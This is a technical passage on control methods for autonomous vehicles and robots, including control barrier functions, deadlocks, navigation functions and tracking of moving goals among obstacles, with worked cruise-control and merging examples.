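The expressions with ∇V and ∇h are V̇ and ḣ written out. The objective is quadratic in u and δ, and the constraints are linear in them, so this is a quadratic program. Engineers had already solved such programs 200 to 1,000 times a second on walking robots and scale-model cars.

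The slack variable δ appears only in the first constraint. If δ = 0, the vehicle approaches its goal at the full rate c, and a positive δ measures how far it falls short of that rate. The safety constraint has no slack, so no value of the weight p lets the controller violate it.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s with a set speed of 24 m/s, 40 m behind a car doing 14 m/s. The safety constraint is a headway of 1.8 s, so h = D − 1.8v = 4 m, with c = 1 and γ = 0.5. To approach its goal at the full rate, the car must accelerate at 2 m/s² or more. To satisfy the safety constraint, it must brake at 2.2 m/s² or more. No action does both, so the program would have no solution if δ were fixed at zero. With the slack, the car brakes at 2.2 m/s² and δ is 33.8. If the lead car were far away, the acceleration would depend on p, and would be 1.97 m/s² with p = 1 but only 0.78 m/s² with p = 0.01.

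This arrangement suits a moving goal because the set speed appears in V but not in h. If a passenger raises the set speed from 24 to 30 m/s, V and δ jump, but the same actions satisfy the safety constraint as before.

Ames and colleagues prove that the program's solution changes gradually as the state changes if the action has no limits, the functions involved are smooth enough, and the action always affects the barrier. They do not prove this when the action is limited.

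### Cruise control, worked through

We now return to the car at its set speed of 24 m/s behind a lead car at a steady 14 m/s. This is an illustration with chosen numbers. The barrier is again h = D − 1.8v, which changes at the rate v_L − v − 1.8a, so the condition ḣ ≥ −γh becomes

a ≤ (γh + v_L − v)/1.8

Substituting the speeds gives a ≤ (γh − 10)/1.8. The table shows the required braking, in m/s², if the car is still travelling at 24 m/s at each gap.

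| Gap D (m) | h (m) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.8 | 2.4 | none |
| 63.2 | 20 | 4.4 | none |
| 50 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 43.2 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Under the older condition ḣ ≥ 0, the car would have to brake at 5.6 m/s² however far away the lead car was.

A car that follows the condition from the start never reaches the lower rows of its column at 24 m/s, because it has already begun to slow down. The next table shows such a car starting far back and braking only as hard as the condition requires.

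| γ | Gap when braking begins (m) | Hardest braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 143 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 53 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 45 | 4.2 |

With a small γ, the car brakes gently but starts slowing down early, so it spends longer below its set speed. With a large γ, the car stays at its set speed for longer and then brakes harder. In every case the car ends up at 14 m/s, 25.2 m behind the lead car.

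In their own simulation, Ames and colleagues gave the car a starting speed of 18 m/s and a set speed of 22 m/s. The lead car started 150 m ahead, travelling at 10 m/s. They set γ to 1 and used a slightly different form of the condition, based on a function that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The car reached its set speed when the headway allowed, settled to the lead car's speed when it did not, and never fell below the 1.8 s headway. However, it exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking because this first version of the program did not limit the force at the wheels.

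### When the brakes are not strong enough

If the brakes can deliver at most 0.4g (3.9 m/s²), the car can't brake as hard as the last row of the first table requires. At D = 43.2 m the car is still in the safe set, but the safety constraint requires 5.6 m/s², so the program is infeasible, meaning it has no solution. It returns no action, so the designer has to supply a fallback.

Full braking is the obvious fallback, but how well it works depends on what the lead car does. If the lead car continues at 14 m/s, the gap falls at most 1.1 m below the required headway and recovers after 1.5 s. If the lead car also brakes at 0.4g, the ego vehicle needs 48.4 m to avoid a collision but has only 43.2 m, so it hits the lead car at 6.4 m/s.

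The fault lies in the choice of h. The definition requires an available action in every safe state, and with limited brakes D − 1.8v does not meet it. Ames and colleagues therefore derived a second barrier, which is non-negative only if the car can keep its headway with the brakes it has, even if the lead car starts braking as hard as it can. When both cars have the same braking limit b and the ego vehicle is much the faster, the gap must be at least

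(v − 1.8b)²/(2b) + 1.8v − v_L²/(2b)

In the illustration, with b = 0.4g, the safe distance is 54.8 m instead of 43.2 m. With the 0.25g that Ames and colleagues allowed for comfort, it is 81.4 m. In their simulation, the car with this barrier began braking earlier, kept its headway and stayed within its force limits. The formula assumes no reaction delay. It also ignores drag, which is a safe simplification because drag helps the car slow down.

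Ames and colleagues treated lane keeping the same way. The barrier is the sideways room left in the lane minus the distance the car needs to stop its sideways motion. In simulation at 27.7 m/s on a curved road, the car stayed within 0.9 m of the lane's centre, and its sideways acceleration stayed under 0.3g. Each barrier comes from a stopping-distance calculation specific to its task. They left open how to find a barrier for vehicles in general, and how to combine cruise control and lane keeping in one program.

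A designer can also adjust γ while the car drives. At D = 50 m and 24 m/s, γ = 0.1 requires braking at 5.2 m/s², which is too much for the brakes, but the program has a solution for any γ of 0.43 or more. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) develops this idea for several constraints. Two constraints can each permit some actions but share none, and a program that has a solution now may have none a few seconds later. The paper gives conditions on how the rates may change that keep at least one action available that satisfies every constraint. The designer can then use any rule for adjusting the rates, even a rough one, because the method replaces each adjustment with the nearest one that meets the conditions.

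One of Parwana and Panagou's rules computes a trust factor for each neighbouring robot, based on how easy the neighbour's current motion makes it to satisfy the constraint. The controller relaxes the constraint for neighbours that give way and tightens it for the others. Parwana and Panagou acknowledge that choosing rates one moment at a time is not optimal in the long run. No rule for choosing γ can help at D = 43.2 m, because h is zero there and so γh is zero for every γ. Only a different barrier or stronger brakes would change the result there.

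### When the constraint itself moves

If the safe set changes with time, h depends on t as well as x, and the safety constraint gains a term:

∂h/∂t + ∇h · (f + Gu) ≥ −γh

The new term, ∂h/∂t, is the rate at which h would change if the vehicle's state stayed the same. Suppose a vehicle that can set its velocity directly is 3 m from the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 2 m, and the obstacle is approaching at 1 m/s. If h is the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius, then h is 5 and ∂h/∂t is −6. For γ = 0.5, the vehicle must retreat at 0.58 m/s or more. Without this term, the controller would let it advance at up to 0.42 m/s.

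The constraint can also move because a setting changes. Suppose the car follows another at 24 m/s with a headway of 1.2 s, and the system raises the required headway to 1.8 s because it starts to rain. If the requirement rises evenly over 10 s, the car must initially brake at 1.2 m/s². If it rises over 2 s, the car must brake at 6.0 m/s², which exceeds the 0.4g limit. The increase must take at least 3.1 s to keep braking within that limit.

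Two papers by Wiltz and Dimarogonas generalise this kind of limit. One of them, *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (2025), starts from a barrier b(x) for a stationary constraint and adds a function of time, λ(t), which enlarges or shrinks the safe set. The method requires b to remain valid for some distance outside its own safe set, where the barrier condition guarantees that the vehicle can return at a certain minimum speed. This ability to return allows the safe set to shrink. Because λ may jump upwards but not downwards, the method allows obstacles to disappear suddenly but not to appear suddenly.

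Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Decoupled Design of Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions via Equivariances*, extend the method to safe sets that change position. They use the fact that many vehicles behave in the same way wherever they are, so a barrier computed for one place also works in another. If p(t) describes the shift, the moving barrier remains valid as long as

|ṗ| ≤ α_p(λ)/(ℓ_b ℓ_D)

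Here α_p(λ) is a guaranteed rate of recovery at depth λ outside the original safe set, ℓ_b is the steepest slope of b, and ℓ_D measures how far a unit change in p moves things. If a vehicle can travel at 2 m/s in any direction and both constants equal 1, the safe set can move at up to just under 2 m/s. A cautious choice of α lowers this limit. The designer needs to know only an upper bound on the speed of the change, not its whole course in advance, but still has to find b, which is the difficult part of the work.

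### Barriers on the direction of travel

A barrier that depends only on distance also places no condition on the action when the controller sets acceleration. If h = D − 5, then ḣ = v_L − v, which does not contain the acceleration a. Designers can instead use a high-order barrier, which applies the barrier condition first to h and then to ḣ + γh, whose derivative contains a. This protects only part of the original safe set and adds more rates to tune.

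The alternative is to build the barrier from velocities. The velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the vehicle and the obstacle both kept their course and speed. For an obstacle that needs 2 m of clearance and is 10 m away, this set is a cone containing all directions of relative motion within 11.5° of the line to the obstacle's centre. Sawarkar, Sangeerth and colleagues (2026) use a barrier that is negative inside this cone and positive outside it in *Sliding Mode Control for Safe Trajectory Tracking with Moving Obstacles Avoidance*. A tracking controller proposes an action, and a quadratic program finds the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition, with a margin for disturbances of limited size. The team tested the method on a small car-like vehicle, a two-wheeled robot and a drone.

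Their guarantee covers only obstacles that move in a straight line at constant speed or in a circle with a known centre and speed. It also requires the vehicle to keep moving forwards, because its steering has no effect at zero speed. This second condition is a serious restriction, since a car in traffic must be able to stop.

*Dynamic Collision Avoidance Using Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) splits the safe velocities into two overlapping halves, one for passing the obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right. The vehicle has to satisfy at least one of the two constraints, and if it satisfies both, it backs away. The controller could solve a separate optimization problem for every combination of these three choices, but M obstacles give 3^M combinations. With three obstacles, this took 310 ms on average, although the controller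 was meant to act every 50 ms. A neural network that chose the side in advance cut the time to 11 ms.

The methods were compared in 600 random simulated tests. In each, a robot with a top speed of 4 m/s crossed a 15 m square with two moving obstacles.

| Method | Reached the goal | Deadlock | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity obstacles, all combinations | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| Velocity obstacles, side chosen by network | 85% | 2% | 13% |
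| High-order distance barrier | 86% | 3% | 11% |

In every row, most failures happen because the program has no solution, and only the slowest method clearly improves on the distance barrier. In a separate test with an obstacle moving at 0.6 m/s, the program with the distance barrier no longer had a solution and the robot did not avoid the obstacle, while the network-guided version reached its goal in 7.9 s.

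Velocity barriers are also cautious in car-following. If the ego vehicle is directly behind the lead car and even slightly faster, its velocity is inside the cone, whether the gap is 10 m or 500 m. The barrier therefore treats an ordinary approach as unsafe from the start. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this caution and suggest that relaxing the velocity constraint and adding a simpler hard constraint based on stopping distance could remedy it.

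### Why the vehicle can stop before it reaches the goal

The car that settles at 14 m/s behind the lead car stays below its set speed as long as the lead car is in front. Meeting the goal constraint would require acceleration, but the safety constraint rules it out, so the solution of the program is a = 0. This is the right behaviour within one lane. When the goal is a location rather than a speed, the same balance can leave a vehicle stopped in front of an obstacle that it could drive around.

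The smallest example is a point vehicle in a plane that can set its velocity u directly. The goal is at the origin, and between the vehicle and the goal is a disc of radius 2 centred at z = (4, 0). We take V = |x|² and h = |x − z|² − 4. The program is then

minimise |u|² + pδ²

subject to 2x · u + c|x|² ≤ δ and 2(x − z) · u ≥ −γh

At the solution of such a program, the slope of the cost must balance the slopes of the constraints, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. These multipliers, λ₁ for the goal and λ₂ for safety, act like the strengths of two forces. The balance for u is

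u = −λ₁x + λ₂(x − z)

and the balance for δ is λ₁ = 2pδ. The first term pulls the vehicle towards the goal and the second pushes it away from the disc. If the vehicle is at rest away from the goal, then u = 0, and three things follow:

- The goal constraint gives δ = c|x|², so λ₁ is positive.
- The two terms cancel, so λ₁x = λ₂(x − z). The vectors x and x − z must point in the same direction, which puts the vehicle on the line through the goal and the disc's centre, on the far side of the disc from the goal.
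- λ₂ is also positive, which is possible only if the safety constraint holds with equality. With u = 0 this means h = 0, so the vehicle is on the edge of the disc.

The only such point is (6, 0). A vehicle that starts at (10, 0) drives straight towards the goal, slows down and comes to rest against the disc, which is a deadlock. Changing p, c or γ affects how quickly the vehicle gets there but not where it stops.

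### When a deadlock traps nearby vehicles

A vehicle that arrives slightly to one side slides along the edge of the disc in whichever direction reduces its distance to the goal. Near (6, 0), that direction leads away from the stopping point, so a small steering error is enough to free the vehicle, though it may be delayed there. Only starting points exactly on the line lead to a permanent stop.

A flatter obstacle can keep the vehicle stuck at its stopping point. Let L be the distance from that point to the goal and R the radius of the obstacle's curve there. If the vehicle moves a short distance s along the edge, its squared distance to the goal changes by about s²(1 − L/R). For the disc, L = 6 and R = 2, so the change is negative and the vehicle slides away. If R is greater than L, the change is positive and the vehicle slides back to the stopping point.

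An ellipse 2 m deep and 12 m wide is roughly the size of a lorry standing across the road. If it replaces the disc, with its centre still 4 m from the goal, L is 5 m and R is 36 m at the stopping point. A vehicle that touches the ellipse anywhere on its near side, except within about 4 cm of either end, slides to the middle of that side and stays there.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2021) established this effect in general in *Control Barrier Function-Based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. An equilibrium is a state in which the vehicle stays at rest, and it is asymptotically stable if vehicles that start near it end up there. Reis and colleagues derived conditions under which equilibria on the edge of the safe set are stable, and showed that stable ones can occur there even with linear dynamics and a single convex obstacle. They also extended the quadratic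 program so that it avoids unwanted equilibria on the edge.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2024) locates the possible equilibria for a broader class of systems and shows that some lie inside the safe set, away from any obstacle. A one-dimensional example shows how the slack can cause this. Suppose the position x drifts away from the goal at rate x, so that ẋ = x + u, and let V = x². Close to the goal, the program allows a small δ because the penalty for it is smaller than the penalty for the effort of holding the vehicle in place. The vehicle stops where x² = 1/(2pc). With p = 100 and c = 1, it stops 0.07 from the goal. A larger p reduces this distance, but never to zero.

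Penalising (u + 2x)² instead of u² solves the problem in this example, because u = −2x already brings the vehicle to the goal and now has zero penalty. For the general case, Tan and Dimarogonas propose a modified program that removes all unwanted equilibria inside the safe set and one type on its edge. It also makes the goal stable for vehicles that start nearby. Other equilibria on the edge can remain. If the vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, no continuous controller can bring it to the goal from every starting point, for topological reasons.

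### Several vehicles at once

Two vehicles can block each other without any fixed obstacle. Suppose two robots approach head-on, each heading for the other's starting point, and must stay 1 m apart. When the gap shrinks to 1 m, each robot's program balances moving toward its goal against keeping the required distance, and both stop.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) analysed such cases in *The Before, During, and After of Multi-robot Deadlock*. Using the same multipliers, they showed that a deadlock is a balance of forces on each robot, and that it occurs on the edge of the safe set, where at least some of the robots are at their minimum distance. They used this geometry to design an algorithm that each robot runs independently. They proved that it resolves the deadlock and takes the robots to their goals, and tested it on small wheeled robots.

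The proof depends on every robot running the algorithm. When two cars meet at a narrow point on a road, the other driver may wait, advance or reverse, and need not follow the algorithm.

The simpler remedies also have limits. A random nudge frees a vehicle from the disc but not from the ellipse, where it would have to move the vehicle almost 6 m sideways. A controller can commit to passing on one side, as in Huang and colleagues' method, but their robots still deadlocked in 2 to 3% of tests, and the program could become infeasible when the network chose the wrong side. The behavioural layer can also move the stopping point out of the way by supplying a new waypoint beside the obstacle, but it must first detect that the vehicle is stuck and not just waiting for traffic to clear.

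## Can a vehicle be guaranteed to follow a moving goal past obstacles?

No continuous controller can reach the goal from every starting point, so the deadlock behind the disc is not specific to the quadratic program. A controller is continuous if a small change in the vehicle's position produces only a small change in its action. Sontag illustrates the problem in *Stability and Stabilization* with a dog trying to reach a stationary cat on the other side of an obstacle. The dog chooses its direction from its present position alone. It passes the obstacle on the left from some places and on the right from others, so there must be two neighbouring places from which it sets off in different directions.

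We can see why by picturing an elastic band around the obstacle, where every point on the band is a vehicle that follows the same continuous rule. If the rule brings all the vehicles to the goal, the whole band eventually lies in a small patch near the goal. The band stays in one piece because vehicles that start next to each other stay next to each other. But a band that encircles an obstacle cannot shrink into a patch beside it unless it snaps or crosses the obstacle. At least one vehicle must therefore collide or fail to arrive. Sontag cites a theorem by the mathematician John Milnor that covers the general case.

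A car has a similar problem even on flat ground with no obstacles. Sontag's second example is a shopping cart whose back wheels cannot slip sideways. If the cart already faces the right way but is 1 m to one side of its goal, it must first turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and no continuous rule can make that choice for all nearby starts. A rule that also depends on time can avoid this problem. The problem affects parking more than driving in traffic, because a rolling car can correct a sideways error by steering.

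### Navigation functions

In *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, Koditschek and Rimon (1990) keep the rule continuous but accept that the vehicle will not reach the goal from a few starting points. Their workspace, which they call a sphere world, is round and contains separate round obstacles. A navigation function φ is 0 at the goal, 1 on the edge of every obstacle and on the outer wall, and between 0 and 1 everywhere else. The vehicle always moves in the direction in which φ falls fastest, so it cannot reach an obstacle or the wall, where φ is 1.

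For a goal at a single point, a suitable function is

φ = J/(J^k + β)^(1/k)

where J is the squared distance to the goal, k is a tuning parameter, and β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the wall. Each factor is zero on its own edge and positive in the free space, so φ = 1 wherever the vehicle would touch something.

The disc from the previous section has a radius of 2 m, and its centre is 4 m from the goal. If both are in a round workspace of radius 20 m centred on the goal, and k = 5, φ has one stationary point apart from the goal. It lies 0.77 m behind the disc, on the line through the goal and the disc's centre. This point is a saddle, because φ rises in both directions along the line and falls to either side of it. A vehicle that starts on the line behind the disc stops at the saddle, but one that starts anywhere else reaches the goal. With k = 20, the saddle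 is 0.16 m from the disc.

In a plane, every such function has at least as many unwanted stationary points as there are obstacles. The designer must choose k so that all of them are saddles, because a local minimum would trap every vehicle that started near it. Koditschek and Rimon also show that the construction works in any workspace that is a smooth deformation of a sphere world. The lorry-shaped ellipse that trapped vehicles under the quadratic program would then create only a saddle. But the designer has to find the deformation, which can be difficult when there are many obstacles or when they move.

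### Committing to one side, or adding noise

The starting points that lead to a saddle form a set of zero area, so a vehicle placed at random will almost certainly avoid them. But *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) points out that under any continuous rule, a worst-case disturbance can keep the vehicle away from the goal, however small the disturbance is. A simple switch between left and right has a related weakness, because small measurement errors near the dividing line can repeatedly reverse the choice while the vehicle drives straight at the obstacle.

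The controller therefore stores its current mode. In its normal mode, it steers the vehicle straight towards the goal. Near an obstacle, it switches to one of two avoidance modes, each with its own auxiliary target, and steers the vehicle around the obstacle towards that target. The conditions for entering and leaving an avoidance mode differ, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. This difference, called hysteresis, prevents a small error from reversing the choice of mode.

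Berkane and colleagues prove that the vehicle reaches the goal from every starting point in the free space without entering an obstacle. The obstacles must be stationary ellipses (or ellipsoids, in three dimensions) that do not overlap, and the goal must lie outside them. The ellipses can be arbitrarily flat, so the theorem covers the lorry. Berkane and colleagues model the vehicle as a point that can take on any velocity instantly.

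Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, keeps the rule smooth and adds random motion. The vehicle heads for the goal at a speed proportional to its distance r, while noise of strength r² pushes it randomly. Close to the goal, r² shrinks faster than r, so the pull toward the goal outweighs the noise. In a plane, with a pull of strength α, the squared distance falls on average once r² is less than α/2. Further away, the noise keeps the vehicle moving until it eventually gets around the obstacles.

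This rule brings the vehicle to the goal with probability one from every starting point, but it doesn't guarantee how soon. In Elamvazhuthi's simulations with a non-convex obstacle, which can enclose a vehicle in a pocket, some vehicles stayed trapped for a long time, though more noise helped free them. In the proof, the vehicle also stays out of obstacles by reflecting off their edges. A car that reaches an obstacle's edge has already hit it, so a road vehicle would need some other way to stay clear.

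### How far the vehicle falls behind

So far the goal has stood still. The simplest way to follow a moving goal g(t) is to make the vehicle's velocity proportional to its error:

ẋ = −k(x − g)

If e = x − g is the error, then ė = −ke − ġ. When the goal's speed never exceeds b, this gives

|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)|e^(−kt) + (b/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

The first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches b/k. A goal that moves in a straight line at speed b produces a lag of exactly b/k, because the vehicle travels at speed b only when k times its error equals b. The table shows the effect of k when the goal moves at 5 m/s.

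| k (per second) | Lag on a straight road (m) | Speed demanded at an error of 20 m (m/s) | Distance cut inside a bend (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 40 | 0.15 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 2 cuts the lag from 10 m to 2.5 m. But if the goal jumps to a point 20 m away, the controller commands a speed of 40 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

The last column is for a goal that follows a bend with a radius of 20 m. The vehicle always heads for the goal's current position, so it cuts the corner and settles on a smaller circle. With k = 0.5, it runs 2.1 m inside the goal's path, which is enough to put a car over the edge of its lane. The vehicle can therefore hit an obstacle even when the goal's path is clear.

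Adding the goal's velocity to the command removes the lag. With ẋ = −k(x − g) + ġ, the error e = x − g obeys ė = −ke and decays to zero. In practice the controller has to estimate ġ, and a velocity error of size w leaves a lag of up to w/k. With k = 0.5 per second, an error of 0.5 m/s can leave a lag of 1 m. The added term moves the vehicle along with the goal even when something is in the way, so the controller still needs a way to avoid obstacles.

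### A moving goal among moving obstacles

Wei, Chen and Tanner, in *Navigation Functions with Moving Destinations and Obstacles*, allow the goal and the obstacles to move at the same time. Their controller recomputes φ from the current positions and sizes and moves the vehicle down its slope. It needs no velocities and no forecast, whereas the reach-avoid computation needs the goal's whole motion in advance. The goal is the surface of a ball around the target, so the vehicle follows at a set distance. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

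- The vehicle is a point, and the controller sets its velocity directly.
- The workspace, the obstacles and the region around the target are all round.
- A minimum distance always separates the obstacles, the target region and the outer wall from one another.
- The speeds of the target and the obstacles have an upper limit, and the vehicle can go much faster than that limit.

Under these conditions, Wei and colleagues prove that the tracking error stays bounded, with a bound that grows with the speeds of the target and the obstacles. If the target eventually stops, the vehicle converges to it. Both results, as well as collision avoidance, require a large enough gain, the factor that converts the slope of φ into a speed. As with the simple tracking law, a higher gain allows for faster motion but requires more speed from the vehicle. The saddles also move with the obstacles and could pass over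 the vehicle. Wei and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they consider the chance of the vehicle staying on one practically zero.

They give explicit lower limits for k, which they describe as conservative. One condition requires k to exceed 2m(ρ − δ)²/δ², where m is the number of obstacles, ρ is the radius of the workspace and δ is a separation parameter. With two obstacles, a radius of 50 m and δ = 1 m, k must exceed 9,604. The disc example above, with a single obstacle and a fixed goal, worked with k = 5.

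In the first simulation, two obstacles slid back and forth on a line between the vehicle and a circling target. The vehicle had to back away twice before it got between them on a later attempt, when the gap opened again. In another scenario, two obstacles tried to block the vehicle. It got round them when its top speed was three times theirs, but not when it was only twice theirs. Wei and colleagues did not run the slower case for longer, so the vehicle might have found a way through later.

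An experiment also tested the method on small rolling robots in a circle of radius 1.5 m, with one fixed obstacle, one moving obstacle and a target that followed a circular path. An overhead camera measured the positions. The pursuing robot reached the circle around the target within about 8 s and followed it for the rest of the minute. This shows that the method tolerates noisy measurements and real motors at low speed, although it was a single demonstration.

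No car can drive three times as fast as the traffic around it on a motorway. The requirement looks more reasonable when speeds are measured relative to the traffic. If the other cars all stay within 2 m/s of 28 m/s, a vehicle that can go 6 m/s faster or slower than the traffic has a threefold advantage. But the theorem would also require it to move sideways at 6 m/s, and the end of an entrance ramp approaches at 28 m/s relative to the traffic. The separation condition also fails if the drivers on either side of a gap close it, because the target region then no longer stays clear of the obstacles.

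### Density functions

Narayanan, Moyalan and Vaidya (2024), in *Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments using Density Functions*, start from how much time vehicles from many different starting points spend in each place. A good controller makes this density high near the goal and almost zero inside obstacles. They choose a density with these properties,

ρ = Ψ/(d² + κ)^α

and let the vehicle climb its slope. Here d is the distance to the goal, and κ and α are positive constants. The factor Ψ has a small value θ inside each obstacle and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge of a surrounding sensing region. Beyond that region, an obstacle has no influence on the vehicle's direction, so the controller can work with local information.

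For a moving goal, the controller adds the goal's velocity to the slope of ρ, which removes the lag once the vehicle is close. From the goal's viewpoint, the goal stands still and the fixed obstacles move, so the proof can use a theorem about moving obstacles. Narayanan and colleagues prove safe arrival from almost every starting point when either the obstacles or the goal moves, but not when both do. They assume that the obstacles are round and stay clear of the goal, that the designer chooses θ and the other constants suitably, and that the controller sets the velocity directly.

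In one of their simulations, six vehicles, each with a heading and a steering rate, cross an intersection and treat one another as moving obstacles. Some slow down and some circle each other before continuing, and all reach their targets. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that gridlock remains possible. The circling would also take up space that a real intersection may not have.

### Turning the safe set into a ball

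A third approach guarantees safety wherever the goal goes, provided that it stays inside a fixed safe set. A neural ODE is a differential equation with a neural network in it, and Liu, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability*, use one that takes the goal as an input. The network learns a smooth, reversible map g from the safe set to a ball. If z is the vehicle's position in the ball and z* is the goal's, the vehicle moves according to

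ż = λ(z* − z)

A ball is convex, which means the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The vehicle always heads for a point inside the ball, so it can never leave, even if the goal moves. The controller then maps this motion back to the real workspace, where the straight line becomes a curve that stays in the safe set.

The goal's speed affects only the tracking error. If it never exceeds b, Liu and colleagues prove that

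|e(t)| ≤ (ν/μ)(|e(0)|e^(−λt) + b/λ)

where ν and μ are the most and the least that the map stretches distances. If the map only changes the scale, ν = μ and the long-term limit is b/λ, the same as for the simple tracking law. With b = 5 m/s, λ = 2 and a stretch ratio of 3, the guarantee is 7.5 m instead of 2.5 m. The actual error may be smaller.

How the controller uses the learned map affects safety. Liu and colleagues compare their rule with ordinary gradient descent on the same distance function. Both reach the goal, but in their example ordinary gradient descent leaves the safe set after the goal changes. The learned map stays the same for every goal, unlike a navigation function, which needs recomputing for each new one.

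The safe set must not contain holes, so the method does not handle obstacles that a vehicle could pass on either side. It allows a car parked at the kerb, which only dents the edge of the free space, but not a traffic island, which makes a hole in it. The safe set also has to stay fixed, which rules out moving traffic, and the method again assumes that the velocity can be chosen freely. Liu and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 sample points from a simulated two-dimensional corridor, using a single goal. It then guided vehicles to a different goal without retraining, but they did not test a moving goal. The guarantee holds only if the learned boundary lies inside the true safe set.

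### Why a car at speed does not fit

A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 5 s and 50 m to stop. If the goal jumps to a point behind the car, the rules above reverse the velocity at once, but a real car would keep moving forward and hit any obstacle within those 50 m. If its sideways acceleration is also limited to 4 m/s², the car cannot turn with a radius of less than 100 m at 20 m/s. It would have to slow to 2.8 m/s to follow the edge of the 2 m disc.

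Narayanan and colleagues suggest using the simple rule to plan a safe motion and a second controller to follow it. They warn that even if the plan is safe, the vehicle may hit something before the second controller has corrected its error. The designer therefore has to know how large that error can become and enlarge the obstacles in the plan accordingly. At 3 m/s the stopping distance is only about 1.1 m, so the necessary margin may be small enough for a car park. At 20 m/s the margin would make most gaps in traffic too small to use.

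Zheng, Simpson-Porco and Mallada (2023), in *Closed-Loop Motion Planning for Differentially Flat Systems*, study vehicles whose heading and controls can be calculated from the path of one point and its derivatives, such as a wheeled robot that cannot move sideways. Their controller steers such a vehicle towards the moving solution of an optimisation problem, and they prove that the error shrinks to zero if the problem is smooth and suitably convex. The method accounts for how wheels roll, but its constraints apply to the vehicle's position, so the limits of brakes and tyres need separate treatment.

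### Moving the goal to a safe place

The controller can also keep the same tracking law but replace the original goal with a projected goal, which is the nearest point to it within a region that is safe for the vehicle. If the original goal is a person walking along the pavement, the projected goal is the nearest point in the kerbside lane, and it moves along the lane as the person walks.

This works well if the region is convex and fixed. A vehicle that starts in the region and obeys ẋ = −k(x − ĝ), where ĝ is the projected goal, always heads for a point in the region and so never leaves it. Projection onto a convex region never moves two points further apart, so ĝ never moves faster than the original goal. The vehicle's distance from ĝ therefore settles to at most b/k. The optimisation problem that Zheng and colleagues pose can express the same idea by minimising the distance to a moving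 target, subject to constraints on position. The solution is the permitted point closest to the target.

Free space around an obstacle is not convex, so the controller must choose a convex part of it and update that choice as the vehicle moves. Suppose the goal is at the origin, the disc is centred at (4, 0), and the vehicle is at (7, 1). A line touching the disc at the point nearest the vehicle separates the vehicle from the disc. The projected goal, which is the point on the vehicle's side of the line closest to the goal, is (5.5, 1.83), so the vehicle moves up and to the left, around the disc. As it moves, the line turns and the projected goal moves around the disc with it. If the vehicle starts at (7, 0), however, the projected goal is (6, 0), at the edge of the disc, and the vehicle stops there. The lorry-shaped ellipse would also trap the vehicle, for the same reason as under the quadratic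 program.

### Holding back a command

A reference governor changes the timing of the goal. It sits between the source of the command and an existing controller that can already settle at a fixed goal. If r is the requested goal and v is the one currently in force, the governor sets

v_new = v + κ(r − v)

with the largest κ between 0 and 1 that passes a test. It predicts how the vehicle would move if v_new never changed again, and the whole predicted motion must satisfy every constraint. If r passes the test, κ is 1 and the command goes through unchanged. If no change is safe, κ is 0 and the old command stays in force. The old command passed the same test one step earlier, so it remains safe as long as the prediction is accurate and no new obstacle appears.

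Suppose a vehicle at rest must move forward 30 m and stop 1 m short of a barrier, and its controller overshoots by 10%. The full command would take it 33 m forward, 2 m past the barrier. The governor first passes on about 28.2 m, because 1.1 × 28.2 is about 31 m, the distance to the barrier. It then releases the remaining 1.8 m as the vehicle settles.

Governors can also make it easier to choose k in the tracking law. With k = 2, the law called for 40 m/s when the error was 20 m. If the vehicle can do only 10 m/s, the governor keeps the goal used by the tracking law at most 5 m ahead of the vehicle. The vehicle then drives at 10 m/s and comes within 5 m of the actual goal, which is moving away at 5 m/s, after 3 s. After that, the lag settles to 2.5 m. With k = 0.5 and no governor, the vehicle also starts at 10 m/s, but it is still 12 m behind after 3 s and never gets closer than 10 m.

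### What a delay costs

If the goal is a street address and the governor waits, the vehicle just arrives later. A moving goal may be harder to reach after the wait, or it may be gone. The vehicle on the entrance ramp needed an acceleration of 2.19 m/s² to meet its gap at the end of the ramp. If a governor delays the merge command by 1 s while the vehicle continues at 20 m/s, the vehicle then needs 3.2 m/s². After a delay of 2 s it needs 5.2 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage at that speed.

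The delayed vehicle also has to arrive faster to catch up. After a 1 s delay, it reaches the end of the ramp at 35 m/s instead of 32.5 m/s, beside traffic moving at 28 m/s. The delay adds little time to decide, since the last moment at which the vehicle can still stop on the ramp moves only from 2.8 s to 2.9 s.

For a fixed goal that satisfies the constraints with some margin, designers can usually show that the governor eventually passes the full command. This guarantee does not extend to every moving goal, because the goal may leave the set of safe commands before the governor can pass the full command. In dense traffic, each gap may be gone by the time the vehicle could safely be commanded into it. The vehicle then never merges and waits at the end of the ramp with κ = 0, even though it satisfies every safety constraint.

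## How much must a vehicle give up because other road users are unpredictable?

A merging vehicle that waits because each gap might close is allowing for what other drivers could do. Suppose two cars in the next lane are travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m apart. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap closes in less than 3 s. The merge on the ramp took 5.7 s, so a controller whose plan had to stay safe whatever other drivers could physically do would never begin it.

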